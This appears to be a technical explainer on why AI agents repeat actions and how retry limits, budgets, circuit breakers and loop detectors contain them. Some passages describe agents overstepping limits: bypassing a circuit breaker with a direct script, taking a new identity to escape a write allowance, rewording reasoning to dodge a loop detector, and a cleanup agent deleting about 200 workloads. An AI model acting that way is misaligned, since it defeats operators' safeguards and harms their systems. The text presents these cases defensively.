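A saved log stops a restarted program from redoing completed steps, but a model that is running normally can still choose the same step again. Repeated text in the context may make another repeat more likely. The model may also find a familiar action more easily than the correct one. It may repeat a step because a summary dropped the record of what the agent did, or because a tool's reply didn't include the reason a call failed. Two agents can get into a loop by replying to every message the other sends. Hostile text in a web page or a tool's reply can also cause loops.

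### How researchers define a repeat

Researchers define loops in different ways, so the rates they report aren't directly comparable. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report by government AI institutes from several countries, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that called the same tool with exactly the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, also compare the results. If *a*ₜ is the call at step *t* and *o*ₜ is its result, step *t* is a looping action when

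(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) for some earlier step *i*.

The earlier step can be anywhere in the run. A run counts as looping if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents, uses the state of the environment. A cycle is a stretch of a run that starts and ends in the same state and contains no shorter cycle, so a single action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A cycle counts as a loop only if it is identical to the cycle just before it. The loop ratio is then

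LR = (actions in loops) / (all actions).

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) count any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in the same trial.

Suppose an agent in a small maze moves right, tries three times to move up into a wall, moves right again and then moves down to the exit. The first attempt at the wall is a cycle but not a loop, because no identical cycle came before it. The next two attempts are loops, so LR = (1 + 1)/6, or 33%. The four definitions give different results for this run:

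| Definition | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | The same call three times in a row | Repetitive |
| Chen and colleagues | A call and result that both occurred before | A looping run with two looping actions |
| *TIDE* | Actions that repeat the cycle just completed | 33% |
| Zenkri and Brock | A sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice | No loop |

Each definition has weaknesses. Seah and colleagues illustrate theirs with an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" into a program three times, but the agent may have been making progress if the program was a maze or an adventure game. *TIDE*'s formula covers an agent that keeps stepping right and then left, but its published pseudocode, followed literally, never counts that pattern. Its reported ratios may therefore be too low for back-and-forth loops.

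These definitions aren't designed to find the duplicates that cost customers money. If an agent charges a card twice, the second charge usually returns a new confirmation number, so Chen and colleagues' rule wouldn't count it as a loop, and two charges are too few to meet Seah and colleagues' rule. Loop rates mostly measure wasted work, so an agent with a low loop rate can still make harmful duplicates.

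### How often models loop

Seah and colleagues tested two unnamed open-source models on security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string. One model made three identical calls in a row in 12.4% of samples and the other in 28.9%. The wording of consecutive reasoning steps overlapped by more than 75% at least once in 3.6% of the first model's samples and 55.3% of the second's. The first model may have looped less partly because it gave up sooner. It abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, compared with under 10% for the second.

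Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, measured whether a model continues a loop that has already started. They ran agents on simulated websites, found runs in which an agent kept issuing the same invalid action, and cut each history off at the third repeat, and some also at the sixth. They then gave these histories to other models and asked for the next action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated the action with no sign of noticing the loop in 23% of cases, GPT-4o in 35% and Llama 3.1 70B in 59%. Another model, o4-mini, scored the responses and agreed with human labels on about three-quarters of a test sample covering the whole benchmark. These figures don't show how often a model would enter a loop.

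*TIDE* tested models on puzzles, household tasks and shopping. The loop ratio reached 63% for Mistral-7B in a maze game called FrozenLake, but was at most 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five environments. Larger models generally looped less, though not in every environment. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Instruct to the 30-billion version cut the ratio from 36.7% to 5.7% on shopping tasks but raised it from 32.0% to 37.7% in FrozenLake.

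Chen and colleagues found much more looping in a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with its full history available, it looped in 21% of its runs on CodeGym, a set of programming problems that agents solve through tool calls. This doesn't necessarily mean that it is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the two papers measure looping differently. Chen and colleagues count a whole run as looping if it contains a single repeated call, while *TIDE* counts only consecutive repeats and divides them by the total number of actions.

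Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash are the newest models in these studies. Li's LIMBO experiment tested later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it counted duplicates, not loops, so it doesn't show how often those models would repeat a useless search in a long task.

### Repeated text and easier actions

A language model is trained to continue text, and a line that has already appeared three times is often followed by a fourth copy. Each repeated call adds another copy to an agent's context, which could make the next repeat more likely. The *MIRAGE-Bench* results fit this explanation, since models continued loops that other models had started. *TIDE* also found that the model's choice of action had unusually low entropy during loops, meaning it put nearly all its probability on one option.

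Other evidence counts against copying as a full explanation. Chen and colleagues tried a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words already in its context. If copying were the main cause of loops, the penalty should have reduced them, but in a single test the loop rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 57% to 66%. This isn't a clean test, because the penalty also discourages the tool names and numbers that a correct call needs. A better test would compare the same history with one, three and six copies of a call. The main *MIRAGE-Bench* scores don't allow this comparison because they combine the third and sixth repeats.

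A model may also repeat an action because the correct one is harder to identify. Suppose it gives a 40% probability to repeating a search and divides the other 60% equally among ten possible next steps, so each gets 6%. If the harness always takes the most likely action, the agent will search again, even though the model gave a higher total probability to doing something else.

In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It kept searching for an unvisited server and getting the same coordinates because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It did mark the server later in the run, so the model was capable of the correct action but had favored repeating the search. At 250 such points, Qwen3-8B gave the action that later broke the loop a higher probability than the looping action only 49.6% of the time.

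Seah and colleagues' automated review also found repetitive actions much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because hard tasks also last longer and produce more errors. Making sampling more random doesn't reliably help either. When Seah and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's tool calls became more than twice as varied, but its average score fell by 39%.

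### Records lost from the context

The cause with the best evidence is a missing record of an earlier call, because Chen and colleagues removed such records and measured the effect. They took 300 histories from CodeGym and made two versions of each, one with the agent's latest completed call and its result, and one without. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

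The exact wording of the record mattered little. At 150 points where the agent had previously looped, it repeated the action 15% of the time with the original record, 18% with a one-line statement of the action and result, and 43% with no record. When a note said the agent had proposed the action but not run it, the agent took the action 74% of the time, the same rate as before it had ever run the action. A plan in the context therefore doesn't replace a record of what the agent did.

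Harnesses lose such records when they summarise a long history to fit the context. In the Qwen and Llama tests, whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the six latest messages and had the same model summarise the rest. The table shows the share of runs with a loop. The Gemini rows cover only tasks long enough to trigger a summary.

| Model | Full history | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
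| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

Llama was the exception, looping just as often with its full history. The Gemini harness summarised at only 1,400 tokens so that short tasks would trigger a summary. Many real agents keep far more text before summarising, so the increase in looping could be smaller for them.

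Chen and colleagues tried to prevent loops with several kinds of summary that list every past action, including a trace of executed calls and a ledger of attempted actions. Qwen3-8B still looped in 52% to 63% of runs, about as often as with an ordinary summary.

One reason is that the model doesn't reliably use the record of its earlier calls. With ordinary summaries, 25% of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. That is close to the 29% loop rate with the full history, so summarising has little to do with these repeats. In another 32% of runs, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. The effect of a record also fades. Qwen3-8B repeated an action 5% of the time just after running it, but 16% of the time at later points where it had looped.

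Small chances of error also add up. Runs with the full history averaged about 12 steps, and the first step can't be a repeat. If each of the other 11 had an independent 3.3% chance of being one, the share of runs with a loop would be

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹¹ ≈ 31%.

The observed figure was 29%. The close match is partly luck, because the 3.3% covers only repeats of the latest call and the steps aren't independent. But it shows how a model that nearly always uses its record can still loop in a large share of runs.

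### Results that don't explain the failure

An agent may also repeat a call because the result gives it no reason to try something else. In one *MIRAGE-Bench* history, an agent looking for an old order kept clicking a link number that didn't exist on the page. Its written reasoning alternated between going to page 1 and page 2, but it sent the same click each time.

Desktop agents have a similar problem when a click misses its target and the screen stays the same. *TIDE* examined recorded runs from five agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and found that clicks made up 31% to 57% of the actions in loops. The environment can matter as much as the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loop ratio was 1.4% on OSWorld and 21.6% on a similar benchmark for Windows.

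Zenkri and Brock studied actions that change nothing, using a simulated mechanical puzzle called a lockbox, whose four moving parts block one another. GPT-4o received a text description of each part's position and chose which part to move. If the part was blocked, the next description was the same as the last. The researchers then falsified some of the feedback by inverting the reported outcome of a move with a fixed probability.

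GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials when feedback was accurate and in about 66% when 40% of the reports were false. Loops occurred in about 80% of trials with accurate feedback, and that share was roughly a quarter lower with the false reports. Across the experiment, loops and success were negatively correlated (r = −0.69). Zenkri and Brock suggest that the false reports broke up loops by giving the agent something new to react to.

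The correlation doesn't show how much loops reduce success, because a trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so failed trials usually last longer and have more time for a loop to occur. The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' finding that, across six Qwen and Gemini models, 60% of looping runs failed compared with 33% of other runs. Zenkri and Brock deliberately changed the feedback, which gives stronger evidence that feedback affects looping, but they used GPT-4o, an old model, and simulated one puzzle. They also didn't test accurate feedback with an explanation, such as which part was in the way. Such feedback would be far more useful to a real agent than false reports.

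Some repeats are sensible, and models can partly distinguish them from loops. Chen and colleagues compared points where the agent had looped with points where an earlier repeat of the call had returned something new. With the record in its context, Qwen3-8B repeated the call 16% of the time at the looping points and 52% of the time at the others.

### Agents that keep answering each other

Conversational loops like those Shapira and colleagues saw can form even if neither agent repeats a tool call. Models are trained to answer requests, so if one agent thanks another, the other may offer more help, and the first may then reply to the offer.

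Suppose each message gets a reply with probability *q*. The expected length of the conversation is

1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*) messages.

If each message gets a reply with probability *q*, a conversation between agents lasts 10 messages on average when *q* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If the agents always reply, the conversation never ends. An agent therefore needs a way to end its turn without sending anything, and it has to use that option often enough to keep conversations short.

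Reply loops can be worse in a group than between two agents. If *n* agents read the same channel and each answers a message from another agent with probability *q*, every message produces *q*(*n* − 1) replies on average. With four agents and *q* = 0.5, each message produces an average of 1.5 replies, so one message would lead to about 58 in the tenth round. Real agents don't reply independently at a fixed rate, but the calculation shows why a modest tendency to answer can be harmless between two agents and make messages multiply among four.

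The loop rates from CodeGym, *TIDE* and the other tests come from agents working alone, so they don't measure this risk. Rules that flag identical calls would also miss many of these conversations, because the wording changes with each message.

### Training on the agent's own recovery

Because models often fail to use the records they have, Chen and colleagues changed the model instead of the summary. Their method, DeLoop, gets its training examples from the agent's own runs:

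1. Run the agent on practice tasks and find each looping action.
2. Look later in the same run for the first action that is neither a looping action nor the same call.
3. Pair the two actions with the history from just before the looping action.
4. Train the model to prefer the later action, given that history.

In the server example, the rejected action is the repeated search and the preferred one is marking the server as visited. The method needs no correct answers or human labels, and it can use failed runs, which supplied about 83% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B.

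The training uses direct preference optimization, a standard way to teach a model from pairs of better and worse outputs. For a history *x*, a preferred action *y*⁺ and a rejected action *y*⁻, it minimises

*L* = −log σ(*β*[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. Both actions in the pair matter, since Qwen3-8B still looped in 38% of runs when Chen and colleagues trained it only to imitate the recoveries.

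The full method reduced loops in every model they trained. These results are from CodeGym with summaries:

| Model | Runs with loops, before → after | Tasks solved, before → after | Average steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
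| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

The two larger Qwen models also solved more tasks. The smaller models mainly improved by doing about the same work in a third of the steps. By contrast, when software only refused repeated calls, Qwen3-8B kept proposing them as often as before.

The trained model loops less partly because it stops sooner. At points where the original Qwen3-8B had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer 24% of the time, up from 4%. It was no more likely to take the action that had originally broken the loop. Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but that doesn't explain the whole effect, since looping also fell from 22% to 4% of the actions taken at steps six to ten.

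Models that looped less didn't always solve more tasks. Chen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with extra examples from other environments. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the model's loop rate fell from 74% to 41%, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

The training also made useful repeats less common. Repeated calls that returned new information fell from 10.6% of Qwen3-8B's steps to 5.8%. An agent waiting for a late payment needs this kind of repeat, because a second check of the account may show a charge that wasn't there the first time.

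## Do retry limits, step limits and budgets stop a runaway agent?

Training made models loop less often in Chen and colleagues' tests, but every trained model still looped in some runs, so harnesses also need limits that apply regardless of the model's output. A retry limit caps how often software resends a failed call, a step limit caps how long the agent runs, and a budget caps what it spends. Any of these can end an expensive loop if it counts what the loop repeats, but none of them prevents a small, harmful repeat. The bookkeeper's agent can charge a customer twice in its first five steps while using only a few cents of model time, which is well within any practical limit.

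### Which errors to retry

A retry is worthwhile if the problem may go away on its own. *Error Handling*, part of the manual for the small agent framework agent-core, lists rate limits, server errors and connection timeouts as errors that the framework retries automatically. This list suits calls to a language model, but not a tool that charges cards, because a timeout or server error doesn't show whether the charge went through.

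| Error | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| The service is busy, or the caller has exceeded its rate limit | Wait, then retry |
| Timeout or server error on a read | Wait, then retry |
| Timeout or server error on a write | Retry with the same idempotency key, or find out what happened first |
| Invalid argument, missing file or refused permission | Don't repeat the same call |

The usual way to wait is exponential backoff, which doubles the longest possible wait after each failure. Random jitter then picks the actual wait, so that a hundred agents that failed together don't all return together. In a common version, the wait before retry *n* is a random time between zero and

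min(*c*, *b* · 2ⁿ⁻¹) seconds.

If *b* is 1 and the ceiling *c* is 30, the upper limits for the first six waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 seconds. Backoff slows a loop but doesn't end it. With these settings and no maximum number of attempts, a client would eventually wait an average of 15 seconds between calls and could make about 5,800 calls a day.

Retries can overload a struggling service even when each call has a retry limit. If every call fails and each caller retries three times, traffic quadruples. A retry budget limits retries across all calls. With a budget of 10% of original requests, the same outage would increase traffic by only 10%.

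Retries also multiply when several layers of software perform them. Suppose the payment company's client library makes four attempts. The tool that uses the library treats its failure as an error and also makes four attempts, and the harness does the same with the tool. One decision by the model can then produce

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls.

If the model repeats the request three times after the final error, the total reaches 256 calls. It is safer to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the error up. A 10% retry budget in every layer would also help by holding the average to about 1.33 (1.1³) calls per request. Hidden retries also increased duplicates in Li's experiments.

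Waiting doesn't help if the error is permanent. In *ChromaFlow*, Mittal (2026) compared two versions of an agent on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The second version, which had extra planning and recovery steps, answered 27 questions correctly, two fewer than the first. Its logs contained 141 Python error reports, up from 62, and 282 mentions of tool failures, up from 170. Its estimated cost was $232, compared with $197 for the first. One of the failure modes Mittal lists is retrying permanent errors, such as an unavailable provider, a missing file or a command that fails every time.

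The lower score may be chance, since six answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. The rise in errors is more striking, but Mittal counted log entries rather than retries of individual tools, so it is unclear how many errors were repeats. Reruns of whole questions can't explain the increase, because the two versions made almost the same number of attempts (57 and 58). Mittal recommends marking permanent failures as non-retryable and capping retries for each tool and task.

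### What a long loop costs

Step limits matter because the cost of a loop usually grows faster than its length. On each turn, meaning one model call and the tool calls it requests, the harness sends the model the whole context again. If the context starts at *s* tokens and grows by *a* tokens per turn, turn *k* reads *s* + (*k* − 1)*a* tokens, and *N* turns read

*Ns* + *aN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens.

An agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per turn reads about 1.5 million tokens over 50 turns and about 127 million over 500, so ten times as many turns use 86 times as many tokens. The model's output adds little by comparison. In a later ChromaFlow run, Mittal logged 11.6 million input tokens over 928 model calls, but only 96,000 output tokens.

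Caching lowers the cost of a loop. Anthropic's Agent SDK, which lets other developers build on the harness behind Claude Code, automatically caches content that stays the same between turns, according to the company's *How the agent loop works*. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for tokens the model read on an earlier turn, the 500-turn loop costs as much as reading 13 million uncached tokens, and the 50-turn loop as much as reading 0.2 million. Both cost much less than they would without caching, but the longer loop still costs about 67 times as much as the shorter one.

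The cost also grows more slowly once the context reaches its maximum size. Anthropic's SDK then replaces older messages with a summary, so no turn can cost more than reading a full context. But summaries made most models loop more in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Default limits and what they count

Some frameworks have no limits unless the developer sets them. Anthropic's SDK has no default limit on turns or spending. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on money, tokens and working time for agents that run on the company's software, but all are off by default.

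The OpenAI Agents SDK limits the number of turns. The default is 10, according to documentation Tessl published for version 0.6.0, and OpenAI's *Running agents* explains what happens at the limit. LangGraph's JavaScript version has a default limit of 25 "super-steps", according to LangChain. For CrewAI, codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, an unofficial guide, gives 25 iterations per task, but other sites give different numbers.

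| Framework | Default limit | What happens at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | None | The run returns an error with no final answer; the developer can resume it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.6.0 | 10 turns | The run raises an exception, unless the developer has supplied a substitute answer |
| LangGraph for JavaScript | 25 super-steps | The run raises an exception |
| CrewAI | 25 iterations per task | The agent stops reasoning about that task |
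| Docker | None | The run stops and names the limit, with no offer to continue |

The agent framework Koog limits an agent to 50 iterations through its *maxAgentIterations* setting. CrewAI, another framework, retries a failed task twice by default, so a task limited to 25 iterations per attempt could use 75 if each retry starts a new count.

Step limits aren't directly comparable across frameworks, because they count different things. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's developer forum, nirgi described an agent that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. Another user explained from the source code that the limit counts super-steps, and that each model call is one super-step and each round of tool calls is another, however many calls run in parallel. The run had therefore used only about 35. A limit of 25 allows about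 twelve rounds of tool calls, so an agent can send 120 emails if the model requests ten in every round.

Developers may raise the limit when a normal task runs into it. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives 1,000 as an example limit for complex workflows that need more than the default. With the token counts above, raising the limit from 25 super-steps to 1,000 increases the worst case from 126,000 input tokens (12 model calls) to 127 million (500 calls), about a thousand times as many.

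A new limit may also fail to take effect. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked locally but the hosted version still stopped at 25. A similar fault could leave an agent running under a higher limit than its developer chose, so the limit is worth testing where the agent will run.

Some limits restart their count partway through. If a user's message is waiting when an agent built on Anthropic's SDK reaches its turn limit, the SDK can start a new turn for that message and count from the beginning. A limit on each run also can't stop two agents that keep answering each other, because every message starts another short run. LangChain therefore offers a separate limit for a whole conversation (a "thread"). An example in its reference allows three model calls per run and ten per thread.

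### Loops that no limit covers

An agent can run away despite a limit if the limit applies to a different loop. Suppose an agent has ten turns to write a report, and a second model then reviews the report and sends it back if it is poor. Each attempt ends within ten turns, but if nothing limits the number of attempts, the process can continue forever.

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, which they described in July 2026, to find such gaps by reading source code without running it. The name refers to "infinite agentic loops". The tool handles Python programs built with eight agent frameworks, and works as follows:

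1. It translates the program into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, loops, stored data and limits. This includes connections that a framework makes behind the scenes, such as passing a tool's result back to the model.
2. It joins these parts into a graph and looks for cycles, which are paths that lead back to where they began.
3. It keeps cycles that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to stored data such as the message history.
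4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A cap on an inner part isn't enough, and neither is an exit that depends on what the model writes.

A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA contains a loop that fails this check. In simplified form, it is:

```
while True:
    reply = call_model(messages)
    if reply is empty:
        messages.append("Respond with a real output.")
    else:
        return reply
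```

The loop normally ends after one pass. But if the model keeps returning empty replies, the program keeps calling it, and each pass makes the context longer. The original function has the usual form of a LangGraph step, so the framework would probably count the whole loop as one super-step, however many times it called the model. Limiting the loop to three attempts and then reporting an error would prevent it from running indefinitely.

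Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 code repositories. It found 340 possible unbounded loops in 264 projects, which GPT-5.5 narrowed to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that were hard to trace, such as a framework's default. The most common problems were retries without a maximum (17 loops), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14).

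The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but this isn't an estimate of how common unbounded loops are. The sample covered only public Python projects with at least one star on GitHub, and companies' private agents may be quite different. IAL-Scan also misses some loops. Hou and colleagues found seven more by reviewing alerts from two other methods, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects that already had candidates, so the other 6,285 had no second check. The results also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the analysis, GPT-5.5 kept 64 of the 68 confirmed loops in one repeat and 60 in the next.

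A loop in the code also doesn't show that an agent ran away in use, and some of the 68 may never have repeated more than once or twice. Conversely, IAL-Scan doesn't check for agents that make no progress but stop at an effective limit, and these can still waste a lot of money if the limit is high.

### Alerts, hard stops and late bills

A spending alert notifies someone, who then has to act, while a hard stop ends the work automatically. Either can come too late if it relies on billing data. As InfoQ explains, AWS Budgets, Amazon's tool for controlling cloud spending, uses the same billing data that can arrive a day late. Even its automatic actions can therefore happen after the money has gone. The overspend is roughly

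spending per hour × hours until the stop.

At $270 an hour, about the DN42 agent's average, a day's delay costs about $6,500 and a ten-minute delay costs $45.

Amazon's activity log, CloudTrail, records the creation of a server or a CloudFormation stack within minutes. InfoQ recommends setting alerts on these events before giving an agent a password or key. The AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt also suggests forbidding the agent's account from launching large machines. This prevents a single oversized purchase, but a looping agent could still launch hundreds of small machines, so the account also needs a limit on their number.

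A harness can track spending on models during a run. Docker's budget counts tokens and money, and ends the run when it crosses a limit. Docker checks the budget only between turns, so a run can exceed the limit by one turn, and Docker won't interrupt a slow tool call to enforce it. If a model has no listed price and the developer doesn't supply one, Docker displays a warning but counts the model's cost as zero.

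Docker's money limit also covers only model use. If an agent with a 50-cent budget launches a server that costs five dollars an hour, the server's cost doesn't count toward the budget. Capping that spending requires a limit in the cloud account or in the tool that launches servers.

Agents that share a named budget in Docker draw on the same money. If each had its own allowance, a run could get around the limit by starting more agents. For example, 100 agents with 50 cents each could spend 50 dollars. Anthropic's budget also covers subagents, which the main agent starts. Once the money runs out, the main agent can't start more subagents, and Claude Code stops those still running in the background.

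Each new session in Docker starts with a new budget. If the limit is 50 cents and a scheduler starts a session every 30 minutes, the agent can spend 24 dollars a day without crossing it. A limit on the whole account would cap the total, but one runaway agent could then use up the money that other agents need. An operator can reduce both risks with a small limit for each session and a larger one for the account.

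### Budgets for writes

An agent can do serious damage while using very few tokens. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, by Malhotra (2026) of Anthropic, describes a cleanup agent that deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, including some long-running training jobs. Part of the agent's command had produced an empty result, which removed the filter, so the command matched every workload instead of only the unused ones. A turn limit might not have helped, because a single command can delete many things.

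Malhotra proposes giving every kind of write a limited allowance that refills over time. After the incident, a neighbouring team capped the number of deletions per hour for each type of resource in each namespace (a separate section of a computing cluster). Deletions below the cap need no approval. A person can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass doesn't work from an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the cleanup after a few tens of deletions.

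If an allowance holds *B* writes and refills at *r* per hour, the number of writes in *t* hours is at most

*B* + *rt*.

With *B* = 20 and *r* = 20, the agent can delete about 20 workloads in the first 90 seconds and 1,220 over a 60-hour weekend. A refilling limit therefore gives people time to respond, but someone still has to notice the problem. Malhotra pairs the limits with alerts on unusual totals, and insists that the alerts reach a person who can act on them.

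The limit also needs a reliable way to identify the caller. If an agent can choose its own name, it can use up one allowance and get another under a new name. In Malhotra's design, all outgoing requests pass through a proxy, a separate program that adds the agent's identity to them. Any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity. Malhotra also uses written instructions, but reports that a sentence in an instruction file works only about 80% of the time.

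Even a strict write limit, such as 20 charges an hour, would let an agent charge the same customer 20 times. Malhotra would require a second person to approve any action that the agent can't undo or where a mistake would do too much damage. This suits large or unusual payments, but a company that wants an agent to handle routine invoices without approval still needs idempotency keys to prevent duplicates.

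### Cutting off useful work

A limit low enough to end loops quickly may also end long but useful tasks. Anthropic describes an agent that fixes failing tests by running them, reading the relevant files, editing one and running the tests again. With a limit of two turns, the agent would spend money but stop just before the edit, leaving the tests unfixed.

Providers have raised some limits to allow longer tasks. Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) announced that the company's workflow service would allow paying customers 10,000 steps by default and up to 25,000 if they raised the limit in the settings. The previous limit of 1,024 forced developers to split longer jobs into several workflows.

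The right limit depends on how often agents loop and how often they need more turns to finish. Suppose input tokens cost $1 per million, and 1 in 1,000 runs gets stuck in the loop described earlier. Raising the limit from 50 turns to 500 adds about $126 to the cost of each stuck run, or 13 cents per run averaged over all runs. If 1 in 100 runs needs the extra turns to finish, and each failure costs $20 of someone's time, the higher limit saves an average of 20 cents per run. With these invented numbers, the higher limit is worth having, but it would not be if loops were twice as common. An operator can estimate both rates from past runs, and those estimates are a better basis for a limit than a framework's default.

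Stopping does less damage if the agent can continue later. Anthropic's SDK returns a session identifier that lets the developer restore the full context and continue with a higher limit. LangGraph can do the same if the harness has saved checkpoints. Without checkpoints, as nirgi noted, the exception doesn't return the partial work to the program that called the agent. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described catching the exception, trying one more round of tool calls, and getting the same exception again.

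A limit does the most harm when it stops an agent between two writes that belong together. If the bookkeeper's agent reaches its limit after charging the customer but before emailing the receipt, the customer has paid but has no receipt. Docker checks limits between turns to avoid interrupting a tool call halfway, but the agent can still stop between the charge and the email.

When a limit stops an agent, the harness may raise an exception. If a scheduler then restarts the whole task, the new run may repeat actions such as charging a customer. If the harness instead ends the run without an error, as LangChain's optional limit on model calls does by default, other software may treat the task as complete.

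When an agent hits a limit, the harness should treat it much like a crash, marking the task as unfinished and resuming it from the saved steps and idempotency keys. The harness can also reserve a few turns so that an agent that has charged a card can send the receipt before it stops. Alternatively, a single tool can both charge the card and send the receipt, so that a turn limit can't stop the agent between the two.

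## Can a circuit breaker or loop detector tell that an agent is stuck?

A step limit stops an agent after a fixed number of steps, whether or not they were useful. Circuit breakers and loop detectors can act much earlier because they check for signs that more calls are pointless. A circuit breaker counts errors from a service, while a loop detector checks the agent's recent actions for repetition without progress.

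### The three states of a circuit breaker

The name comes from the electrical switch that cuts the current when a circuit carries too much. Michael Nygard introduced the term to software in the 2007 book *Release It!*, according to Semicolony's *Circuit breaker*, and Netflix's Hystrix library made it common from 2012. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* places the breaker in a proxy between the program and the service. It has three states:

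- **Closed:** Calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
- **Open:** There were too many failures within a set period, so the breaker refuses every call at once and starts a timer.
- **Half-open:** The timer has run out, and the breaker lets a call through as a trial. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the timer starts again.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is looking up exchange rates for a batch of foreign invoices when the rate service goes down. The circuit breaker opens after five failures within a minute and waits 60 seconds before allowing a trial request.

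| Time | What happens to the agent's call | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | It succeeds | Closed |
| 0:10 to 0:50 | Five calls in a row fail | Open |
| 1:05 | The breaker refuses it without contacting the service | Open |
| 1:55 | The breaker is half-open and tries it, but it fails | Open for another 60 seconds |
| 3:00 | The breaker is half-open and tries it, and it succeeds | Closed, with no failures counted |

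The trial should be harmless, like this rate lookup. If the breaker used a card charge as its trial and the charge timed out, the agent would have another payment with an unknown outcome.

Developers also have to choose which errors count toward tripping the breaker. The sample code in *Circuit Breaker* counts only timeouts, so one agent sending invalid card numbers can't cut off the payment service for everyone else. But this breaker wouldn't stop an agent that repeats an invalid request forever. A breaker that separately counts each agent's errors with each tool would cover that case, and might have stopped the accounting agent that reportedly called a broken formatting tool thousands of times.

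### What the model learns when the breaker opens

A refusal from an open breaker is less worrying than a timeout because the request never reached the service and can't have taken effect. The harness should include this in the error message, along with when the model can try again and whether it may use another tool. If the model receives only "error", it may reword the call and try again. The breaker would refuse that call too, but the extra model turn would still cost money.

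AWS's *AGENTCOST04-BP03 Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results* recommends switching automatically to an alternative tool when a cutoff trips. This works well for exchange rates, since a second provider can supply the same number. With payments, switching could charge the customer twice, because the second payment company won't recognise the first one's idempotency key. The harness should find out whether any charge that timed out went through before it allows a switch.

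An agent may also bypass the breaker without permission. If the breaker covers only the exchange-rate tool, an agent with command-line access can write a script that contacts the same service directly. Placing the breaker in a proxy that handles all outgoing requests prevents this.

### Fifty emails and no errors

An agent that sends the same receipt fifty times may get fifty confirmations. The failure count then stays at zero, so the breaker stays closed. The DN42 agent's duplicate stacks may also have looked healthy, since each deployment apparently worked. Detecting loops like these requires checking what the agent is doing.

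The simplest detectors look for identical calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that hashes each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the 20 most recent hashes, and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added the check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only consecutive identical calls, so any call with different arguments resets the count. It sends the model a reminder after five identical calls and ends the run after eight if they all fail in the same way. An agent that successfully sent the same email fifty times in a row would get one reminder, after the fifth email, and this rule would never stop it.

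OpenHands, an open-source platform for software-development agents, also compares results. According to its *Agent Stuck Detector*, it flags four identical pairs of call and result, three identical calls that end in errors, or two pairs that alternate for six cycles. But if the mail service returns a new message number each time, no two results match and the platform doesn't flag the fifty emails. OpenHands also compares the thoughts that the model writes alongside its actions, so a model that words its reasoning differently each time could avoid a match even if the calls and results were identical.

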